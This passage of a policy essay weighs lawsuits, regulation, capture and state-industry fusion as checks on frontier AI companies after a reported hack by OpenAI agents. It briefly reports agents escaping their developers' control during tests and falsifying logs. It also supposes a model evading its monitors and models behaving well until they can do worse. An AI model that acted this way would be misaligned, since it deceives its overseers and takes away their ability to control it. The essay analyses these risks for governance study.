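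California's case is about the Hugging Face hack. The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI chose to test its models, and rejects talk of AI running amok. The complaint relies on two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state says OpenAI misled people when it promised secure tests and constant monitoring. The state also says that experiments that endanger any computer on the internet are a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

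OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, they would owe a total of $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted each person OpenAI misled. Surrendering profits could also be expensive, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models is likely to matter more to the public than any of these payments.

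The nonprofits ask for much more. Their target is the whole frontier industry, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want a court to bar the companies from developing products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude any further. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

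- making AI systems that improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

Much of the evidence is the companies' own warnings. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint cites Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and says the defendants "are not wrong".

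The nonprofits have a harder case than California does. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, while the attorney general has not. The nonprofits are also asking the court to act mainly to prevent a future disaster. Courts can use nuisance law to prevent harm, but judges disagree about how broadly it applies. In August 2026 New Mexico won a $567 million nuisance order against Meta, on top of a $375 million jury penalty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had applied nuisance law too broadly.

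There are also traditional damages cases. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits in San Francisco that accuse OpenAI of negligence, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. These suits are closer to the idea of injured people acting for themselves, but they concern what chatbots told their users and have little to do with catastrophic risk.

A court order, unlike damages, takes the decision away from a company's managers. If the nonprofits won everything they asked for, one trial judge in San Francisco would have stopped the most important projects of five companies, a bigger veto than the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce. The judge would have to give reasons and follow the law, and higher courts could reverse the order, but it would still be odd to praise the result as decentralised.

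### Courts that act after the harm

Weil argues that the expectation of liability can prevent harm, even though a lawsuit over a death comes too late to prevent that death. If companies know in advance that they will have to pay for a near miss, they will take precautions, and ideally no court will ever have to award damages. He accepts that judges may take too long to create this expectation one case at a time, which is another reason he wants legislation.

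The reply is convincing only if managers believe that the accident could happen and that the company would still exist to pay for it. A penalty will not deter a manager who thinks the risk is zero. A company that hopes to dominate the world economy within three years may also care little about a verdict that comes in five. Compulsory insurance would help with both problems, because the company would have to pay the premium before the release.

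Court orders can come earlier than damages. On September 28, Florida asked a state court in Highlands County to halt OpenAI's development work, according to the News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). Claims Journal reports that after the filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI had other reasons to pause that autumn, so the filing may not have caused the pause. The request was still pending in mid-November, and a company that chose to keep training could have done so in the meantime.

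### Tracing harm to a developer

A person who sues must show that the defendant caused the harm. Weil thinks this is easier for AI than for climate change, where emissions mix together and no victim can show whose did the damage. With AI, a particular system usually harms particular people. The incidents of 2026 mostly support him. Investigators traced the attacks on Hugging Face and the Australian health portal to OpenAI's agents, even though agents had falsified some of the logs.

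Proving that a company's model contributed to the harm could be much harder after a pandemic, when nobody knows whether the person who made the virus used a model, or which one. Several companies may also share responsibility, for example if one trains a model, a second adapts it and a third sells it. In many states, an injured person could collect full damages from any liable company and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

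Weil concedes that courts can't hold companies liable for some indirect harms. If a company publishes a powerful model, a rival may hurry to keep up and release something unsafe, but people harmed by the rival's product can't sue the first company for starting the race. He also accepts that nobody could bring a tort case over election interference or misinformation. Liability would also do little to restrain a government that used a dangerous model itself, because governments are generally immune from lawsuits unless they agree to them, and officials care more about political consequences than financial ones.

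### Juries as representatives of the public

If democratic accountability means answering to voters, juries have very little of it. Voters do not elect jurors and cannot remove them after a bad verdict. Jurors seldom have to explain their decisions, and they may know nothing about AI before the trial.

Juries have democratic merits. They consist of ordinary people whom the court summons more or less at random, and they can make the richest company in the country answer a question from someone it has injured. Jurors go home after the verdict, so a company has no time to befriend them and no future job to offer them. They also hear evidence from both sides, which most voters do not. In Pettit's terms, a jury gives people a form of contestatory control, though it gives them no say in who runs the company or what the company does next. Juries do not always favour the plaintiff against a large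 AI company. In May 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's $150 billion suit against OpenAI, which did not concern safety (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Juries may play no part in the two November lawsuits. California's highest court ruled in 2020 that there is no right to a jury under the Unfair Competition Law, even when the state asks for civil penalties. The decision would fall to a judge whom local voters can eventually remove, which gives it a more familiar kind of democratic legitimacy. Florida did ask for a jury, but OpenAI moved that case to federal court in July, arguing that one of the state's claims depended on federal law. Tom's Hardware describes this as an attempt to avoid a state jury, and Florida called the move "preposterous".

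The more serious complaint about Weil's plan is that juries' awards would be inconsistent. He wants juries, with help from experts, to estimate how likely a catastrophe would have seemed to a reasonable developer before the release. For each way a model might cause a catastrophe, evaluators could estimate the chance that the model was capable of it, and the chance that it would do it if it could. But a jury that put the risk in the example at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000,000 would award $100 billion instead of $10 billion, and no existing test could show which estimate was right.

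Weil replies that juries already put dollar amounts on pain and suffering, and that regulators also have to guess how large a risk is before deciding how strict to be. A jury at least makes its guess after seeing how the model failed. He adds that random errors do little damage as long as juries don't consistently award too much or too little, because companies respond to the average award they expect. That is a good answer if there are many cases. When Filan suggested that ten cases would be much better than one, Weil agreed that more would help. With a single case, a wrong guess could bankrupt a fairly careful company or let a reckless one pay almost nothing.

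The economist Robin Hanson has proposed reducing the jury's discretion with a fixed checklist of ways in which AI could kill everyone. The more items an accident matched, the higher the damages would be. Weil thinks Hanson's formula is arbitrary and that many items on the list, such as whether a system improves itself, do not have yes-or-no answers. But he would welcome a better formula in a statute. Elected legislators would then settle the most political part of the calculation, and jurors would only have to estimate the inputs.

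### One state's verdict and national policy

Developers usually sell the same model across the whole country. If a jury in San Francisco made one kind of training ruinously expensive, the company would probably stop doing it everywhere, and people in Ohio would live with a policy that no Ohio voter, legislator or juror had approved. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court said that a state may not punish a company for conduct that was lawful where it took place. That limits what a jury can punish, but a company may still change its national practice to avoid another lawsuit.

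Weil regards the wide effect of one state's law as an advantage. He told Filan that "one state doing it would get you a lot of value", both by improving safety and by putting the subject on the political agenda. Whether this is democratic depends on how Congress responds, since it can override state tort law and so reject a policy that one state has imposed on the country. But Congress is slow, and a company might give up a useful product years before Congress acted.

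A company could also move somewhere with weaker liability laws. Weil answers that it could still be sued in the states where its model hurts people. That works well within the United States, but a foreign developer with no American assets could ignore a US court's judgment, and Weil admits that only treaties would solve this.

Having many courts hear similar cases does not guarantee many independent opinions. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) noticed that the eight state complaints from October have the same lawyers and contain long identical passages. The judges will still decide separately, so a bad argument that succeeds in one case may fail in another. But the choice of arguments was much more centralised than the number of cases suggests.

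### Fewer accidents without less danger

A company that must pay for near misses has an incentive to eliminate them, but the catastrophic risk might remain. For example, the company could train a model not to deceive people in drug trials while doing nothing about the model's ability to deceive engineers. Weil says he is worried about this failure mode.

His formula is partly a response to it. Suppose the company in the worked example makes the accident ten times less likely, at 1 in 10,000, without reducing the chance of catastrophe. The award if the accident happens rises to $100 billion, so the expected cost remains $10 million. The company can lower its expected punitive damages only by reducing the catastrophic risk.

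That holds until the award exceeds what the company can pay. If the company could pay at most $10 billion, making the accident ten times rarer but ten times worse would cut its expected cost to $1 million, while leaving the public in as much danger as before. If the company eliminated small accidents altogether, it would pay nothing until a large one happened. The most capable models might prevent small accidents for their developers by behaving well until they had a chance to do something much worse.

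A company could also keep its accidents quiet. People can't sue over a break-in they don't know about, and OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when the victim got in touch. Under Polinsky and Shavell's theory, a court should multiply the damages by four if only one victim in four finds out and sues. But the court would need to know how many accidents stayed hidden, so lawsuits work better alongside laws that require companies to report accidents.

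Weil's formula does not account for settlements. The victims of the $50 million accident own the legal claim, although the catastrophic risk fell on everybody. They might reasonably accept $1 billion today over a small chance of collecting $10 billion after years of appeals. If companies expected such settlements, they would count only a tenth of the risk, and the evidence about the near miss might never become public. A state attorney general has less reason to accept a low, secret settlement, but may have political reasons to settle or never to sue.

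Weil accepts that a backstop may be necessary if small accidents seldom precede large ones. He mentions the Food and Drug Administration's approach, which requires a company to prove that a drug is safe before selling it. Under that approach, an official would again decide which models may be released.

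## Regulatory capture: when companies control their regulator

AI companies have a reason to influence any official who decides which models may reach the market. If they succeed, they still make the decisions themselves, but with official approval. Howard warned of this in 2023, and it threatens premise 4 of the check argument, that public institutions are more accountable to the public than the firms are.

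### What counts as capture

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as industry influence on policymakers that results in a policy against the public interest. By this definition, a company that lobbies for an exemption and fails has not captured its regulator. A bad rule that officials came up with themselves is not capture either. Nor is it capture when a company's engineers correctly persuade an agency that a planned test is useless, because the public benefits from that lobbying.

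Rules that favour large firms are harder to classify. Suppose a law makes every developer spend $50 million a year on protecting its model weights. Anthropic could easily afford this, but a start-up might close. The law is flawed if the protection isn't worth what it costs the public, or if a cheaper kind would have worked as well. It is capture only if the large firms' influence explains the flaw. To prove capture, a critic therefore has to know what a good rule would have looked like. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would often have disagreed about which rules are good.

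### Stigler's mechanism and Yandle's alliance

George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that regulation mostly serves the industry it covers, because the industry wants it more than anyone else opposes it. Suppose a rule costs each of 200 million customers an extra $5 a year and brings five companies an extra $200 million each. Each company can profitably spend millions defending the rule, but a customer has little reason to spend an afternoon writing to Congress about $5, so legislators hear mainly from the companies. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

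By Stigler's logic, capture can also produce rules that are too weak. An AI company gains a lot from releasing a model six months early, while each member of the public bears only a small extra risk. The theory predicts that the companies will be better organised than the public, but not whether they will ask for strict rules that keep rivals out or for lenient ones.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained how profit seekers find respectable allies. In his example, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because legal shops were their competitors. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that such alliances need not be cynical.

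In AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists, and companies that keep their model weights private would be the bootleggers. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, made roughly this charge in July 2026, suggesting that Anthropic was using safety concerns to protect its business, according to Quartz (2026). He did so after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with public weights that came close to the best American models at lower cost. Amodei conceded that a ban on such models "would protect U.S. AI companies from competition", but denied that this had ever been his goal and proposed other policies instead.

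Even if Sacks were right about the motive, the rule could still be a good one, since a bootlegger can profit from a law that also prevents drunken accidents. The motive matters more for the rule's details, because advocates may care only that somebody tests dangerous models, while a company will push for a version of the test that its own models already pass.

### Routes into an AI regulator

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. The experts named agenda-setting, which means shaping what policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and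 control of information in nine.

Most of the experts feared capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not believe companies had already captured American AI policy.

The researchers used a small, non-random sample and recorded what informed people believed, not how much influence the companies had. Their work also predates all of the state laws. Another of the three experts said AI companies were not trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet built successful businesses from their products. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic is now worth well over a trillion dollars.

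The routes that the experts described still exist:

- **Expertise.** Officials depend on what the companies know, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that the dominant companies who supply this knowledge have interests of their own. von Knebel adds that regulators struggle to hire specialists because private companies pay more.
- **Staff.** A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. One expert expected much more of this once rules existed, because the people who wrote them would be so valuable to the companies.
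- **Money.** Companies donate to campaigns, help to fund technical advisers in Congress, and supply academics with grants and computing power. In 2023, industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI.
- **Information.** A company can withhold awkward facts and publicise flattering ones. It can also move the argument onto technical ground where it has all the statistics, which one expert compared to debating strategy with the military.

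Ball says that capture need not be corrupt, and an official who has dinner with the same five executives every month may sincerely come to see the problem as they do.

More recently, AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* sorted the industry's methods into a new classification and compared them with those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. It recommended binding rules on contact between government and industry. Companies' record on particular bills is a better test of how often they succeed, since a classification can only describe how they try to influence policy.

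### What the companies did

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, which is evidence against the claim that frontier rules serve the leading firms. The bill was the first big test of that claim. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to keep the ability to shut a model down, and the attorney general could have sued those that did not. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September.

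| Measure | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Elon Musk; Anthropic cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI, which asked for a stronger version in 2026 |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Anthropic | Technology trade groups |
| Federal preemption of state AI laws (2025) | OpenAI, Google | Anthropic, which opposed a ten-year ban on state laws |
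| A national AI regulator (2026) | Hassabis, Altman, Musk, Nadella | Zuckerberg |

Most of the money went to opponents of strict rules. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million for the 2026 midterm elections. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman in a personal capacity, and Joe Lonsdale, who later warned that safety rules could create an oligopoly. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta financed its own committees. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In 2025, Meta also spent about $26 million on federal lobbying across all subjects, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about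 $3 million each.

According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), Zuckerberg did not ask President Trump to scrap the plan for a national regulator when they spoke in August, but argued that the people appointed to it should share Trump's light-touch approach. A company that can't prevent a regulator may still influence who runs it, and so get one that seldom restricts the company.

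The record contradicts the simple claim that the leading firms want frontier rules to keep others out, since most of them fought the strictest bill. The RAISE Act lost its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, the kind of weakening Wei's experts feared. This doesn't prove capture, because Governor Hochul may have been right that the bill was vague.

Anthropic fits the claim better. It has supported rules that its rivals opposed, and a law like SB 53 added little to its costs because it already published a safety framework. One of Wei's experts said a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that competitors have to spend money to catch up. But in 2024 and 2025 Anthropic was smaller than OpenAI or Google, and most of the competitors it would have burdened were very large companies.

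According to Fortune (2026), Amodei answers that the rules his company supported either exempt firms that spend little on training or cover only the most advanced models. These limits protect small start-ups but not companies about to reach the frontier, which are the competitors an established firm has most reason to fear.

### The request for an antitrust waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei asked AI companies to slow down together because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face hack had shown what a swarm of disobedient agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, so that none would lose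 business by slowing down alone.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had already warned that this might prevent labs from agreeing to a pause. Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He thought government mediation would help but said the government would not need to take part, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

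Antitrust enforcers worry about agreements to slow down because companies can profit from them whether or not the slower pace makes anyone safer. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year competing, and each ends up with half the market. If they agree to halve their spending, each saves $5 billion a year and keeps its share, but their customers get worse products than they would have had. An outsider can't tell from the agreement alone why the companies made it.

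Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, reacted within days. He said that companies asking for new regulations and an exemption at once want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Trump administration has since called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown and said that safety was up to each company, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg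 distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Because Meta was behind, a slowdown could have hurt it as much as it helped Anthropic.

On September 18, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint cites no leaked documents and instead treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance. Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They want triple damages and a court order against the slowdown.

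The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and it may not need to. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that people who think competition is harmful must take that argument to Congress. The companies can still argue that talking about safety does not amount to agreeing to slow down.

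The subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful companies controlled its safety. His position is very close to the argument for regulation as a democratic check, since he accepts the danger and wants someone other than the companies to deal with it.

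A waiver would have been easier to defend if officials had attended the talks, published what the companies agreed and ended the arrangement after a fixed time. Even without a waiver, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives its formal view of a planned collaboration. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, recommends this to keep an AI security coalition from becoming a front for a cartel. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that existing law allows more joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests. But a letter that approves shared safety tests would not necessarily cover an agreement to delay the release of better models, which Amodei thought was the most urgent part.

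*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a law with speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. This partly answers the cartel charge, because legislators would set the limit in public and could change it. A speed limit could still help whichever company is ahead when it takes effect, so Congress would have to check that it didn't simply preserve Anthropic's lead.

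### When a captured regulator is worse than none

Advocates of regulation reply that the possibility of capture is a poor reason to leave decisions with the firms, because without a regulator the firms' managers already decide for themselves. If California's Office of Emergency Services ignored every safety report it received, the companies would do roughly what they would have done without the law, though the public would lose some money and might feel safer than it should.

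Legislators can also make capture harder. Wei and colleagues recommend hiring technical specialists into government, funding research independently of the industry, restricting the jobs officials can take after leaving government, and bringing in outside groups before drafting laws. Tripartism would go further and give these groups a right to sue. Most of the experts doubted that publishing lists of lobbyists' meetings would be enough, and many saw no specific remedy for officials' admiration of famous chief executives. It helps more if the states and the courts can act too.

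The reply fails when a law gives companies something they could not have obtained on their own. A captured agency with a veto could delay a rival's model. One that could grant immunity from lawsuits would remove an existing check. So would a federal law that overrode state laws and left enforcement to an official friendly to the companies. The waiver as Amodei first described it has the same flaw, because it would have let competitors legally make agreements with no official present.

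A disclosure law such as SB 53 carries little danger from regulatory capture, because it gives companies no control over their rivals and no protection from lawsuits. September's Senate draft carries much more, because it would override state AI laws, and companies that captured the federal regulator would then face no state AI laws.

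## State–industry fusion: when regulator and company become partners

In state–industry fusion, government and AI companies depend on each other so closely that neither limits the other, even if the regulator never comes to serve the companies. Suppose an army plans its operations with one company's model. If the model begins to evade its monitors, officials have a reason to keep quiet because they don't want to lose it. The company also has a reason to let the army use the model to spy on citizens if the army asks, because the army is its largest customer.

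In fusion, the state and the company each need something from the other, so neither is in charge. This differs from capture, where the company controls the regulator, and from nationalisation, where the state owns the company and can tell it what to do. Fusion also goes further than ordinary procurement. A government that buys laptops from a company can still fine it, because other companies sell laptops too. Procurement turns into fusion when neither the government nor the supplier can easily replace the other.

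When regulator and company become partners, the public loses both a government that will restrain the companies and companies that can refuse the government. McGarry (2026), in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, worries mainly about the second loss. He argues that even a self-interested business such as Anthropic is a counterweight to the state, an idea he borrows from Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought that associations of all kinds protect individuals too weak to resist a government alone. McGarry also objects to calling state control democratic. He writes that when the Pentagon punished Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of Claude, the officials acted for their own reasons, not the public's.

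The argument that safety regulation leads to fusion has four steps:

1. Officials who oversee frontier models get access to them.
2. Officials who see what the models can do want to use them.
3. Companies that cooperate gain contracts and protection.
4. Each side then has a reason to shield the other from the public.

Conclusion: oversight that was meant to limit the companies' power joins it to the state's.

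### The June 2 executive order

The best test of these steps so far is the Trump administration's system for examining new models. The Week's *AI* quotes a journalist saying that Anthropic's Mythos model, with its superior hacking abilities, had "spooked the national security apparatus". By May 5 the Commerce Department had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On June 2 the president signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which "covered frontier models" qualify for voluntary early government access of up to 30 days. The developer and the government can then choose together which trusted partners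 get the model next.

This kind of oversight does give officials access to the model, but other kinds do not. SB 53 gives California's officials documents, and an Illinois auditor can inspect a company without any official using the model. Officials can also buy access to a commercial model like other customers, so the testing mainly gives them access earlier.

The order also supports the claim that officials want to use what they test. It tells the government's cybersecurity agency to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. This makes sense because a model that can find flaws in software can help defenders repair them before attackers exploit them. The NSA's position is more awkward because it breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones,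 so it could use the ability it is supposed to assess as a danger. The order says that access should come with limits on use and disclosure, but leaves the details to the framework that agencies design with developers.

It is less clear that companies gain much by cooperating. They learn how the tests work, which outsiders do not, and TechTarget suggests that taking part may be an unofficial requirement for businesses with government contracts. But the order gives nobody immunity from lawsuits. It also rules out a compulsory licence, although some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The law firm Haug Partners, in *AI Regulation in Development* (2026), doubts that developers in a race for customers will see a reason to wait for a government review. In late June the White House was still urging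 Meta to sign up (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026), which suggests that the rewards were not large.

Secrecy can help a regulator and a company shield one another. The administration finished its testing framework in early August but had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources familiar with the discussions, who said that only participating companies would see the details. Keeping particular tests secret can stop a developer from training a model to pass them, but it is harder to justify hiding what happens to a company whose model does badly.

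However, the government suspended two Anthropic models in June, soon after the order, and Haug Partners' account indicates that it had lifted the restrictions by July 1. The suspension shows that officials were not too dependent on Anthropic to act against it. But Anthropic had already quarrelled with the Pentagon, so the suspension is weak evidence of how officials would treat a company they liked.

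### Equity stakes and public ownership

Owning shares in AI companies would give the government a much more direct interest in their success. On June 5, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. In early July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman was suggesting every leading AI company give 5 percent of its equity to US sovereign funds.

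PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) contradicts earlier reports that officials had held preliminary talks with Anthropic, as well as OpenAI, about shares or profit sharing. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to go further and own 50 percent of the large AI companies.

Trump argued that Americans would like AI better if they shared in its success, and that a stake would make them rich (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Anthropic ended its first day of trading in November valued at $1.75 trillion. At that valuation, a 5 percent stake would have been worth about $260 per American.

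The example from the discussion of countervailing power illustrates how a government stake in a company might affect a safety decision. In that example, the company would earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model six months early, and the public would bear an expected loss of $300 million. If the company paid the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the government would collect $21 million from the early release even if it owned no shares. The table adds the government's share of the after-tax profit.

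| Government's stake | Tax | Share of after-tax profit | Total gain from early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $21 million | $0 | $21 million |
| 5 percent | $21 million | about $4 million | about $25 million |
| 50 percent | $21 million | $39.5 million | $60.5 million |

A 5 percent stake adds little to the financial interest the government already has through taxes. Even a government that owned half the shares would block the release if it counted the public's $300 million loss. But the official who decides might be held responsible for the value of the shares and not for the accident. In Stigler's terms, the two large powers would then share the gains at the public's expense, without the company having to offer a bribe.

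Owning shares can also distort a government's decisions in a way that collecting taxes does not. The government taxes OpenAI and Anthropic alike, but if it owned part of OpenAI alone, it would profit from delaying Anthropic's next model. Altman's plan would reduce that temptation by taking shares from every leading company, but the government would still have a reason to protect them all from newcomers and expensive safety rules.

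*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes the possible conflict between owning a stake in OpenAI and regulating it. *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) links the offer to political pressure over both profit sharing and the risks of OpenAI's models. This link matters to the fusion argument because it suggests a company might hand over shares partly to make officials less worried about safety.

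Sanders's proposal is closer to nationalisation than to fusion. If the shares carried votes, the government could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, and with a few allies it could choose the board. The public would gain influence over training and internal use, which most safety laws barely touch. But the government would also gain the power to direct the company, and any regulator that restrained the company would reduce the value of the government's own shares.

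### Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes all of these plans in the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalisation. He thinks both rest on the mistaken idea that AI is too important to leave to competition and decentralised experiment.

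Thierer mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which AI products will work, so firms have to try different things and let customers choose. If the government partly owned the AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He expects them to choose for political reasons and the industry to stagnate. He adds that state control over communications technology has historically endangered free speech as well as innovation.

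The argument is convincing against a government that picks winners, but less convincing as a defence of the present market, because customers can find out which chatbot is more useful but not which company's internal model is likely to escape.

Thierer prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulations to government ownership. A law that covers half a dozen frontier developers may be narrower than he has in mind, but it can apply the same rule to each of them, and the government has no shares to protect when it enforces it. His case against soft nationalisation therefore supports keeping regulation separate from ownership more than it supports no regulation.

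### Military dependence and the Super Intelligence Force

Armed forces can become dependent on AI companies even where there is no safety law. The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic before their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and McGarry says the Pentagon should simply have ended the contract and found another developer. That remedy works well while several companies sell comparable models. If one company's models became much better than the rest, the Pentagon could switch only by accepting a worse model than rival militaries might have, and it would find it hard to support a safety order against its supplier.

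The government can also try to make the dependence less equal. AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026) cites a Politico report that the administration was considering an order to stop companies from "interfering" with the government's use of their models. Such a rule, made through procurement policy, would weaken a company's power to refuse a dangerous use without helping the public check the company or the government.

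On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, adds that it must complete a report on AI's risks and opportunities, and on the federal government's responsibilities, within 120 days, by February 1, 2027.

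The members include the defense secretary and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whose department uses AI, and Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission can take AI companies to court. Ferguson now sits on a body whose mission is to keep the AI industry in the lead, though he has openly distrusted the companies' request for an antitrust exemption and is unlikely to help shield them. On December 3 the administration's task force also agreed with the companies on deadlines for hiring auditors under the September accord, so it is both promoting the industry and following up on the companies' safety promises.

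Most of these developments did not come from safety regulation:

| Development in 2026 | Where it came from | Shared interest it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department testing agreements | Voluntary safety and security testing | Weak: officials see models early |
| June 2 order | Cybersecurity policy | Moderate: agencies that test models may also use them |
| Talks about equity stakes | Industrial policy and profit sharing | Strong if the government takes shares |
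| Sanders's proposal | Public ownership | Very strong: the government would own half |
| Super Intelligence Force | Industrial and security policy | Moderate: one body promotes AI and handles its risks |
| Military use of commercial models | Procurement | Strong if the military can't change supplier |

None of the six comes from a compulsory safety law such as SB 53, so it is hard to blame such laws for the partnership. The testing arrangements fit the fusion argument best, but the strongest shared interests would come from shares and military contracts, which a government can pursue while opposing regulation altogether.

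### A leader who uses AI to seize power

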